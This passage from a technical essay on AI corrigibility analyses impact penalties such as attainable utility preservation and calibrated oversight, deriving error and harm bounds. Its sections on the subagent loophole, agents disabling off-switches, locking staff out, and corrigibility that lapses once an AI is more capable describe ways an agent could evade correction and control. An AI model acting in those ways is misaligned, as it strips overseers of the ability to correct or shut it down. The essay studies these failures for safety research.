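Soares and colleagues expect small flaws to cause trouble because almost any rational agent has a reason to preserve its present preferences, including the flawed ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author, has also warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. To turn this view into a theorem, its defenders would need a lower bound showing that the loss stays large as the error shrinks. The value-loss lemma rules that out when the worst-case error becomes small. They could argue instead that the worst-case error never becomes small in a rich space of actions, and the examples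 above support them. Or they could argue that the margin for compliance is negative, because an agent usually scores lower by its present objective if it lets people change that objective. The second argument is better for corrigibility in particular, because it does not depend on finding an exotic action that the objective overrates.

The examples do not establish that training finds every gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that, in a simplified model of language-model training, reward errors confined to improbable outputs have little effect for a limited time. If the errors are at most 1, the vectors that describe the outputs have length at most 1, and the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability below about one in a million, then the trained policy stays within 1 per cent total variation of the policy that correct rewards would have produced, for one unit of training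 time. For two units, the starting probability must be below about one in 24 billion. The required probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem limits how soon training can exploit a gap but does not rule out that it eventually will. The theorem covers only one prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients, but it does refute the claim that any gap in a reward will quickly dominate training.

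Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the opposing view in a 2017 essay also titled *Corrigibility*. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent remain correctable. Such an agent doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press "off", or that they object to being misled. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only approximately, it can work out that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. It will therefore help with repairs and build successors that are more corrigible than itself. Christiano calls the result a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designs that start close enough to corrigibility become more corrigible.

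He limits the claim in several ways. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values gets no such protection, since a slight difference in values would make them adversaries. Some perturbations that look small would still push an agent out of the basin, and learned corrigibility may not be robust. He describes the argument as "not at all formal". According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to repair broken safety measures. They made this a requirement for a design, whereas Christiano expects it to follow from approximate corrigibility.

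A bound of Christiano's kind would need a repair rate. Here is one way to write it, again as an exercise and not a published result. Let $e_t$ be the worst-case error of generation $t$, and suppose that every agent with an error below some limit $E$ produces a successor with

$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; r\,e_t + n,$$

where $r$ is the share of the old error that survives repair and $n$ is the new error that the redesign introduces. If $r$ is below 1, the limit on the error settles at $n/(1-r)$, provided that the first agent's error and this value are both below $E$. With $n = 0.01$, it settles at 0.02 when repairs remove half of the error and at 0.1 when they remove a tenth. Either would be safe for a perfect planner with a margin of 0.4. If the error instead grows by 5 per cent per generation, with nothing new added, an initial 0.01 becomes 0.11 after fifty generations. The essay gives reasons to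 expect $r$ to be below 1. It supplies no value for $r$, $n$ or $E$.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay written in reply, disputes the assumption that one rate applies to all of the error. It compares an AI to a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but they can't test whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For an AI, the storm is the stage at which it has helped to run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Training against observed bad behaviour may remove the behaviour, and with it the evidence, but leave the cause in place. An agent that wants to help can't foresee how it will change any better than its developers can.

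In the notation above, repair reduces only visible error. If each redesign adds 0.001 of undetectable error, that error reaches 0.2 after 200 generations, at which point the margin of 0.4 gives no protection. The essay acknowledges that fixing more faults improves the odds, but predicts that the benefit will level off early and that the approach as a whole will almost certainly fail. This prediction is based on the author's attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every test, and the essay acknowledges that many of these may be implausible. Developers could get some evidence by planting faults in a system, hiding them from the people and models that repair it, and counting how many survive. The count would estimate $r$ only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

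## Impact penalties: from errors in the penalty to harm done

Designers use an impact penalty to limit the damage from a wrong objective without having to list every kind of damage. But the penalty depends on estimates, which will contain errors. A degradation bound for such a design has to link errors in the estimates to errors in the penalty, and then the penalty to harm. The first step is a short calculation, but the second needs an assumption about which actions receive a penalty, and the best-known objections to impact penalties are cases where that assumption fails.

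### How AUP works

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation for cases where designers give an agent a reward function, then notice a mistake and correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive factory equipment. Such damage reduces the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so a penalty on changes in that ability might catch it even if nobody has written down the right goal.

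The designers supply a primary reward $R$, a set of $N$ auxiliary reward functions, and a no-op action $\varnothing$ that stands for doing nothing for one step. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest expected discounted total of auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued only that reward afterwards. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in these attainable values, compared with doing nothing:

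$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|.$$

The agent then maximizes the discounted total of

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{P(s,a)}{S(s)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $S(s)$ is a scaling term. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, $S(s)$ can be the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. Designers can instead use the penalty of some mild reference action.

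Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 6 and 4 if it waits. A shortcut through a shelf of vases would change them to 3 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so at $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the paper's experiments, the shortcut's reward falls by about 0.27.

The penalty counts the rise from 4 to 5 as well as the fall from 6 to 3. Turner and colleagues chose absolute changes because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from evading shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, evading them raises its attainable values compared with doing nothing.

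### What Turner and colleagues proved

Their main theorem is that the agent's AUP values converge with probability one, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, even though the AUP reward keeps changing while the agent learns to maximize it. The reward changes because the agent learns its auxiliary values and its AUP values at the same time. It learns both by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates value estimates after each step.

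A second result is that if the scale is the penalty of a reference action, multiplying every auxiliary reward by a positive constant $c$ and adding another constant leaves the AUP reward unchanged, because both the penalty and the scale are multiplied by $c$. Multiplying the primary reward by $c$ also leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the designers multiply $\lambda$ by $c$. The experiments use the sum of attainable values as the scale, so adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards can change the AUP reward. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to every attainable value. If the rewards originally lay between 0 and 1, this at least doubles the scale and so at least halves the scaled penalty.

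Neither result is a degradation bound, because neither includes the correct reward function. Both would hold even if the agent's auxiliary goals were unrelated to anything people care about.

The evidence about harm came from five small gridworlds, where an agent might push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Full AUP avoided the side effect in all five, while an ordinary Q-learner failed in three. Each simplified version of AUP failed at least once. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough for full AUP to avoid the side effects.

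### From auxiliary values to the penalty

If each auxiliary value is wrong by at most $e$, the difference between two of them is wrong by at most $2e$. Taking the absolute value can't increase this error, so the whole penalty, summed over $N$ goals, is wrong by at most $2Ne$. With five goals and an error of at most 0.05 in each value, the bound is 0.5. The actual error is often smaller, because an overestimate that affects an action and the no-op equally cancels out. The convergence proof in *Conservative Agency* uses the same inequality.

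Division by the scale complicates matters. If the scale is the sum of the no-op values, it can be wrong by $Ne$, and a little algebra limits the error in the scaled penalty to

$$\frac{Ne\,(2 + P/S)}{S - Ne},$$

provided that $S$ exceeds $Ne$. Take $N = 5$, $e = 0.05$ and a true scaled penalty of 0.2. The limit is about 0.12 when the scale is 5 and 2.2 when it is 0.5. The scale is small when the agent could achieve little after doing nothing, as when a shutdown is imminent, so the scaled penalty is least reliable in a situation that matters for corrigibility. Designers could avoid this by setting a minimum for the scale.

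The error $e$ can also be large to begin with. By the standard result in the previous section, a world model that is wrong by 0.001 in each transition can shift a discounted value by about 62 when the discount factor is 0.996, where the largest possible value is 250. For 30 auxiliary goals, the limit on the penalty's error is then about 3,700, or half of the largest possible penalty. The bound is linear in the error, but the constant is too large to be of use. (Nayebi has proposed a version of AUP that uses the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, which are a further source of error.)

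### From the penalty to harm

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) supplies the second link and the assumption it needs. The paper replaces AUP's attainable values with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks, and drops the scaling term. The agent chooses from a list of candidate actions that includes a harmless baseline action $a_0$. It picks the candidate with the highest $U(a) - \lambda P(a)$, or the baseline if there is a tie. The main method adjusts $\lambda$ during operation, but an appendix gives results for a fixed $\lambda$.

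Let $k$ be the smallest penalty of any harmful candidate, and let $B$ be the most by which any candidate's utility exceeds the baseline's. The baseline has no penalty, so for every harmful action $a$

$$\big[U(a) - \lambda P(a)\big] - U(a_0) \;\le\; B - \lambda k.$$

If $\lambda$ is at least $B/k$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the agent never chooses a harmful action. This holds however wrong the objective $U$ is, as long as no gain exceeds $B$, which designers can ensure by keeping utilities within a fixed range. The quantilizer's bound also holds however wrong the objective is.

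If each of $N$ evaluators' scores is off by at most $e$, a harmful action's measured penalty could be as low as $k - 2Ne$ instead of $k$. The weight must then be at least $B/(k - 2Ne)$, and the result applies only if $k$ is greater than $2Ne$. The table shows the results for $k = 1$ and $N = 5$.

| Error per evaluator | Lowest measured penalty of a harmful action | Weight that suffices | A useful action with gain $B$ surely beats the baseline if its true penalty is below |
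|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | $B$ | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | $1.25B$ | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | $2B$ | 0 (never) |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | $5B$ | never |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | $10B$ | never |
| 0.10 | 0 | none | never |

An error of 0.05 in the penalty doubles the weight needed. The guarantee weakens smoothly as the error grows, then fails at 0.10, where the measured penalty of a harmful action may be zero and the theorem no longer guarantees that any weight is enough.

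The designers must also set the weight above $B/k$ in advance. At exactly $B/k$, any error can let a harmful action through. In this example, a weight of $2B/k$ allows for an error of 0.05 and a weight of $10B/k$ allows for 0.09, but no weight is large enough to allow for 0.10.

The last column, an elementary extension of the published result, shows how this slack affects useful actions. Errors can also inflate the penalty of a useful action by $2Ne$, so the action is sure to beat the baseline only if its true penalty is below $k - 4Ne$. The guarantee that the agent will do anything useful therefore fails at half the error at which the safety guarantee fails.

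Adding evaluators does not necessarily help, because the condition $k > 2Ne$ requires a harmful action to change the scores by more than $2e$ on average. If a harm changes one of 30 scores by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the theorem applies only if $e$ is below about 0.017. With that one evaluator alone, it would apply for any $e$ below 0.5.

Overman and Bayati also treat harms of different sizes. Let $h(a)$ be the harm from an action, and suppose that its penalty is always at least $c\,h(a)$ for some positive constant $c$. A weight of $B/(c\varepsilon)$ then excludes every action with harm of $\varepsilon$ or more. Combining this with their error lemma gives a degradation bound, though they do not state it in this form. The chosen action must score at least as well as the baseline, so its measured penalty is at most $B/\lambda$ and its true penalty at most $B/\lambda + 2Ne$. Hence

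$$h \;\le\; \frac{B/\lambda + 2Ne}{c}.$$

An agent with planning error $g$ adds $g/\lambda$ to the numerator. With $B = c = 1$, $N = 5$ and $\lambda = 10$, the bound on harm is 0.2 for an error of 0.01 and 0.6 for an error of 0.05. If the greatest possible harm is 1, the bound rules nothing out once the error reaches 0.09. This bound does not fail suddenly, as the earlier condition does, because it allows small harms. It applies to each decision separately, so the harm from many decisions can add up.

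Both versions depend on the harmful action with the smallest penalty. If even one seriously harmful action has no penalty, $k$ and $c$ are zero and no weight gives a guarantee, even if every auxiliary value is exact.

### Harmful actions with little or no penalty

Some harms do not affect the agent's abilities. A factory robot that copies confidential documents can still stack pallets and clean floors as well as before, so if those tasks are the auxiliary goals, there is no penalty for the copying. With more auxiliary goals, the penalty covers more harms, but it can still miss some even if the goals include everything people want. Suppose people want two jobs done, each job takes one unit of material, and two units are available. If the agent burns one unit, it can still do either job, so with one auxiliary goal for each job the penalty is zero, even though nobody can now complete both.

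A badly chosen baseline causes a different kind of failure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. With the first, the starting state, agents in a simulated restaurant took a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. With the second, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be broken, as it would have been without them.

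AUP uses the third, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and so avoids both problems. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then has no penalty, because the crash would spill it too. This case also violates Overman and Bayati's assumption that the baseline is harmless. Raising the penalty's weight here makes the agent more dangerous, because it pushes the agent toward the baseline, which is letting go of the wheel.

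The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stays on. After one no-op it could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now has a penalty of only 1. Comparing with the shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at a discount factor of 0.996. AUP with the one-step comparison left the switch alone only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. But finishing the task in these gridworlds ends the episode and reduces all auxiliary values to zero, which gives a scaled penalty of exactly 1, so the agent never finished its task when $\lambda$ was above 1. No value of $\lambda$ therefore made this version both correctable and useful. Full AUP, which simulates several steps of inaction, avoided the problem.

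For an agent that does look ahead, disabling an off-switch should be an easy case, because shutdown removes the ability to pursue almost any goal and so $k$ is large for this violation. But the outcome also depends on which direction of change is penalised. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction from the start as the baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, while those penalised for changes in either direction did not. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising increases can also stop an agent from making desirable changes.

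### The subagent loophole

AUP measures what one agent could achieve, but that agent might build another. *Appendix*, a post about how such a subagent could become powerful, notes that the subagent would have many ways to set the first agent's expected rewards so that the penalty stays very low.

Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching a button, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent is ten steps away, its attainable value is 0.35. A shortcut that leaves it three steps away would raise this to 0.73, for a penalty of 0.38. But if a subagent will then hold the agent in place for seven steps, reaching the button again takes ten steps, and the penalty is zero. The subagent can meanwhile do anything else without penalty, as long as the first agent's attainable values stay where they would have been.

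Building the subagent may itself incur a penalty. One proposal adds an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent exists, so that building it changes how much of that reward the agent can attain. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of Soares and colleagues' paper, replied in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks is impossible. This objection is not decisive, since the reward only has to single out the starting state. His stronger objection is that the penalty is zero once the subagent exists, so a penalty for building it is enough only if it exceeds the penalties the agent would otherwise incur.

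The weight formula shows how large the difference can be. If the penalty for building a subagent is 5 and the weight is 2, the agent loses 10 reward once. If the subagent brings in an extra 0.5 per step with no further penalty, that extra reward is worth 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent builds the subagent. A weight of 10 would prevent this, but the designers would need to know how much an unrestricted subagent could ever gain to choose that weight. Better estimates of the auxiliary values do not help, because the loophole exists even when the estimates are perfect.

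### Relative reachability and low-impact AI

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced before AUP, uses states where AUP uses auxiliary goals. With discounting, a state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there. Without discounting, it is 1 for any state the agent can reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline, and gains do not count. Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state.

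Because the penalty is an average, an error of $e$ in each reachability changes it by at most $2e$, however many states there are. The link between the penalty and harm is weaker. Suppose each state records which of many vases are intact, the agent can break vases but not repair them, and there is no discounting. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. If every vase matters equally, the constant $c$ is about 0.1 for ten vases and 0.01 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but errors in those weights would affect $c$.

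Their experiments also don't show how a designer would find a suitable penalty weight. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best performance by the designer's true standard, which the agent could not observe. The successes therefore show that a good weight existed, but someone who could not measure harm could not have found it this way.

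Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the objective $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the task utility, $R$ is now the impact and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. They keep $u$ bounded so that no gain on the task can outweigh an unlimited impact. The baseline is a world where the AI never turned on because noise in a wire happened to block its start signal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, say that low impact is hard to define formally, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer several definitions.

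One impact penalty describes the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and $R$ is the largest difference in any cell's probability between a world with the AI and one without it. Errors of up to $e$ in the probabilities change $R$ by at most $2e$. But $R$ can be tiny even when the harm is enormous. If the future is spread evenly over a billion cells without the AI and over a different billion with it, $R$ is one in a billion, although the AI has completely changed which cells are possible. Total variation would be 1 here, and it does limit harm if the cells record everything that matters. But it adds up the differences over all cells, so small errors in billions of probabilities could add up to more than the true difference.

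Armstrong and Levinstein give another definition that avoids this conflict. They define $R$ as the largest change in the expected value of any utility function in a large set. If the set contains the true human utility function, the harm cannot exceed $R$, so $c$ is 1. If the AI can also keep $R$ at zero by doing nothing, the earlier argument limits harm to $B/\mu + 2e$, where $e$ is now the error in each expected value. If the set contains only an approximation that is within $\delta$ of the human function on every outcome, the limit rises by $2\delta$. Armstrong and Levinstein do not derive this bound, but it follows from their definition in a few lines.

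But such a set must be broad, so some function in it will probably assign a large change to almost any useful action. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that there may be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy or later AI development. They also warn that the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous as designers gradually lower $\mu$. For example, if a useful action has a gain of 0.3 and an impact of 0.2, and a harmful one has a gain of 1 and an impact of 0.5, the AI does nothing when $\mu$ is above 2 and chooses the harmful action when it is below 2, so no weight selects the useful one. Turner and colleagues were more optimistic, and suggested that designers could seemingly reduce AUP's weight until the agent became effective. Reducing the weight this way is safe only if a useful action offers more gain per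 unit of penalty than any harmful one.

### Would correlated goals be enough?

Defenders of AUP reply that the auxiliary goals don't have to include the human one. If the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others, preserving it for some goals should preserve it for the rest. Turner and colleagues take AUP's success with five random goals as evidence. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) still describes the connection to the correct goal as a hope.

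A simple model suggests why five goals could be enough in a gridworld. Suppose the agent can end in one of many final states, and each auxiliary goal gives every final state an independent random reward. An action that rules out a fraction $f$ of these states lowers a goal's attainable value only if it rules out that goal's best state, which has probability $f$. The chance that no goal's attainable value falls is therefore $(1-f)^N$ for $N$ goals. If half of the states are lost, this chance is 3 per cent with five goals and about one in a billion with thirty. But if one state in a thousand is lost, the chance is 97 per cent even with thirty goals, and the lost state may be the one that people wanted. More goals are needed when the agent searches over many actions. For 10,000 actions that each rule out half of the states, a union bound requires 20 goals to keep the chance that any action leaves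 every goal's value unchanged below 1 per cent. Even then, the model guarantees only that some auxiliary value changes, and the change may be small.

To turn the reply into a theorem, its defenders would need a limit on human losses that holds for every available action. One sufficient condition is that a weighted sum of the auxiliary values matches the human attainable value to within $\delta$ for every action in a given state, apart from a constant, with no weight larger than $w$ in size. An action could then lower the human value by at most $wP + 2\delta$, and the agent's choice by at most

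$$w\left(\frac{B}{\lambda} + 2Ne\right) + 2\delta.$$

A high correlation between penalty and harm does not establish this condition, for the same reason that a low average error does not limit a maximizer's loss. Suppose penalty and harm are equal for 9,999 actions, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding one action with a harm of 1 and no penalty still leaves the correlation above 0.999.

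The condition also refers to what people can achieve, whereas AUP measures what the agent can achieve. A robot that locks the staff out of a factory may keep all its abilities while the staff lose the ability to correct it. The proof would have to connect the two, for example by showing that in a certain class of environments people can't lose much control unless what the agent can achieve also changes.

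## Choosing the strength of an impact penalty with a guarantee

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough. If the weight is too low, the agent can take harmful actions, but raising it too far leaves the agent doing nothing. Designers can estimate a safe range before they switch the agent on, or adjust the weight as violations occur.

### Setting the weight in advance

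Alex Turner, who proposed AUP and posts online as TurnTrout, argues in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) that four numbers are enough to ensure that the first plan the agent adopts is reasonable. The agent chooses once from a finite set of plans. Each plan has an impact of zero or more and a score between 0 and 1 on the agent's objective, and the agent picks the plan that maximizes score minus $\lambda$ times impact. For a task with many steps, a plan is a whole policy and its impact is the discounted total of its penalties.

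Some plans are satisfactory, meaning they do the job well enough, and some are catastrophic. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the lowest and highest scores of satisfactory plans, $I_s$ the largest impact of a satisfactory plan, and $I_c$ the smallest impact of a catastrophic one. When computing $I_s$, we can ignore any satisfactory plan if another plan scores at least as high with less impact.

The proof compares plans in pairs. A plan with a higher score and a higher impact beats another exactly when $\lambda$ is below the extra score divided by the extra impact. The best satisfactory plan scores at least $u_1-u_0$ more than any plan that falls short, for at most $I_s$ more impact. A catastrophe scores at most $1-u_0$ more than a satisfactory plan, for at least $I_c-I_s$ more impact. The agent therefore avoids both inadequate and catastrophic plans if

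$$\frac{1-u_0}{I_c-I_s} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{u_1-u_0}{I_s}.$$

In TurnTrout's example, satisfactory plans score between 0.4 and 0.7, and every catastrophe has at least ten times their impact. With $I_s = 1$ and $I_c = 10$, any weight between about 0.067 and 0.3 works. At 0.29, the best satisfactory plan is worth 0.41 after the penalty, and a catastrophe with a perfect score is worth −1.9. The ends of the range differ by a factor of 4.5. (TurnTrout calls this a 4.5-buffer, but by the post's own definition, the factor minus one, it is 3.5.)

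The designers don't need to know how much the objective overrates catastrophes, because no score exceeds 1. A commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that a plan's utility could be high enough to outweigh any penalty, and preferred a hard limit on impact. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded. That assumption matters in this example because the range would disappear if scores could reach 3.1.

Suppose the designers choose 0.29 and one of their four numbers is wrong. These cases follow from the formula but are not TurnTrout's own.

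| True value, where it differs from the estimate | Weights that work | Result at 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.067 to 0.30 | satisfactory plan |
| Least catastrophic impact is 4, not 10 | 0.20 to 0.30 | satisfactory plan |
| Least catastrophic impact is 2, not 10 | none | possible catastrophe |
| Satisfactory plans have impacts up to 2, not 1 | 0.075 to 0.15 | possibly too little |
| Best satisfactory plan scores 0.5, not 0.7 | 0.067 to 0.10 | possibly too little |
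| A plan must score 0.6 to be satisfactory, not 0.4 | 0.044 to 0.10 | possibly too little |

If the weight is near the top of the range, only an overestimate of $I_c$ is immediately dangerous. The other mistakes make the agent too cautious, and the designers will probably respond by lowering the weight. Halving the weight each time can't skip a range whose ends differ by a factor of 4.5, but dividing it by ten could. If no weight works, lowering the weight may move the agent directly from a useless plan to a catastrophic one, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned.

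Errors in the impact measure shrink the range of workable weights from both ends. If each measured impact can be wrong by 0.5, the range in TurnTrout's example runs from 0.075 to 0.2, and at an error of 1.75 no weight works. The designers also need impacts in absolute units, because the ratio between $I_c$ and $I_s$ does not determine where the range lies. TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance $1/\lambda$ equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it in steps of that size.

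The theorem as written has a gap, because it requires only one plan with a score between $u_0$ and $u_1$, but the proof needs a plan that reaches $u_1$. Suppose doing nothing scores 0.49, the only satisfactory plan scores 0.51 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophe scores 1 with an impact of 10. If the designers define satisfactory scores as 0.5 to 0.7, the formula gives weights between 0.056 and 0.2. The agent does nothing at any of these weights and chooses the catastrophe once the weight drops below 0.051, so the satisfactory plan is not the best one at any weight.

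TurnTrout concedes that designers would still have to argue informally for the ratio between the impacts. They can't make such an argument for the harms described in the previous section, which incur little or no penalty.

### Adjusting the weight during operation

Overman and Bayati don't need these estimates because they use observed violations to set the weight. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the penalty from the previous section, which adds up how far each evaluator's score for an action differs from its score for the harmless baseline. The evaluators can disagree about which action is best, because any difference adds to the penalty.

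After each action, someone observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The system then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target loss rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one violation.

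Let $\bar\lambda$ be a safe weight, meaning that the agent incurs no loss at that weight or any higher one. If the initial weight $\lambda_0$ is at most $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average loss over the first $n$ steps satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

The proof sums the updates. After $n$ steps, the weight has changed by $\eta$ times the total loss minus $\eta n\alpha$, so the average loss equals $\alpha + (\lambda_n - \lambda_0)/(\eta n)$. When the weight is at or above $\bar\lambda$, there are no losses, so it can't rise. From below, it can overshoot $\bar\lambda$ by at most one step of size $\eta$. Replacing $\lambda_n$ with its upper bound $\bar\lambda + \eta$ gives the theorem. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

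With a target of 5 per cent, a step size of 0.1, an initial weight of 0 and a safe weight of 1, the extra term over 100 steps is $11/100$, so the violation rate is guaranteed to be at most 16 per cent. Over 1,000 steps the guarantee is 6.1 per cent. The bound is nearly exact, because an adversary who causes a violation whenever the weight is below 1 can cause 15 in 100 steps, 11 of them in the first 11 steps. Overman and Bayati use a similar construction to prove that the extra term can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

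The designers don't need to know the safe weight to run the method, but they do need it to calculate the guarantee. Errors in the evaluators' scores affect the bound through that number. In the previous section's notation, a safe weight is $B/(k-2Ne)$, so starting from zero the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{B}{\eta\,(k-2Ne)} + 1\right).$$

With $B = k = 1$, five evaluators and the same target and step size, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is 6.1 per cent for exact scores, 7.1 per cent if each score has an error of 0.05, and 15.1 per cent if the error is 0.09. The long-run target is the same in all three cases, but the average takes longer to approach it as the error grows. This is a degradation bound, though Overman and Bayati state its two halves separately. The guarantee fails at an error of 0.10, as the fixed-weight guarantee did. If a harmful action has no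 measured penalty and a higher utility than every alternative, the agent can take it at every step even as the weight rises without limit.

A larger step size shrinks the extra term. With $\eta = 1$, the first example's guarantee over 100 steps falls from 16 to 7 per cent, but a single violation raises the weight by 0.95 and may make the agent needlessly cautious for some time. After many safe steps, the rule can also push the weight below zero, which rewards the agent for actions that the evaluators score differently from the baseline. Stopping the weight at zero prevents this, and the upper bound still holds because the weight is never lower than the rule would make it.

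### The harmless baseline and imperfect feedback

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced the update rule as part of a general method for adjusting a system's caution based on its past losses. Its theorem requires less of the baseline than CCO does. The system only has to be eventually safe, meaning that for some number of steps $K$, any $K$ cautious steps in a row have an average loss no higher than the target. This allows for a robot that needs several steps to change course. The 1 in the bound becomes $K$, so with $K = 10$ the guarantee of 16 per cent becomes 25 per cent.

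A safe fallback must still exist, and for the driver on the winding road, doing nothing was not safe. Lekeufack and colleagues note that establishing that a safe decision exists requires knowledge of the particular domain. They also tested a simulated robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, where the quantity to control was its distance from people. The robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but with a step size near zero it faced almost no penalty for approaching people and hit them.

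People may also observe losses late or inaccurately. Overman and Bayati show that if the errors in the observed losses average zero whatever has happened before, then with probability $1-\delta$ they add at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

to the bound, where $\sigma$ measures the typical size of an error. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, this is 2.4 percentage points over 100 steps. A delay of up to $D$ steps adds $D/n$, so a delay of 20 steps raises the guarantee in the example to 36 per cent over 100 steps and 8.1 per cent over 1,000.

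Bias is more serious, because if the observed loss can be wrong by up to $\sigma$ in a consistent direction, the bound permanently rises by $\sigma$. A monitor that misses half of all violations at random would let the true long-run rate reach 10 per cent when the target is 5 per cent, because the rule controls only reported violations. It counts each missed violation as a safe step and lowers the weight afterwards. If the monitor never detects one kind of violation, the bound does not limit how often that kind occurs.

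### Tests on text-based games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games that tracks ethical violations such as deception and theft. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for their value in the game, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The initial weight was 0 and the step size was 0.1. The results for *Hero of Kendrickstone* are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

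| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates are much closer to the targets than the theorem guarantees. If the safe weight were 1, the guaranteed limits would be 16, 21 and 26 per cent, and the last is higher than the agent's violation rate without any penalty. At the 5 per cent target, the agent lost most of the reward it had gained by departing from the baseline. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the rates were 6.1, 8.2 and 12.0 per cent for the same targets, compared with 30 per cent without the penalty. An experiment with coding agents also produced violation rates close to the targets.

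The games are a better test of the update rule than of the evaluators. Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations, and the baseline in each situation was the action with the fewest of them. An operator with such reliable labels before each action could choose the baseline and have no avoidable violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond the unavoidable minimum, which can exceed 1, whereas the theorem covers losses only up to 1. The same proof works for losses up to $M$ if $M$ replaces the final 1 in the bound.

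### A limit on frequency

CCO limits an average over losses that have already happened. Suppose a system with a target of 5 per cent causes an irreversible disaster once in 10,000 steps. Because the largest possible loss is 1, the disaster adds 0.01 percentage points to the average. The weight rises by 0.095, then returns to its previous value after 19 safe steps.

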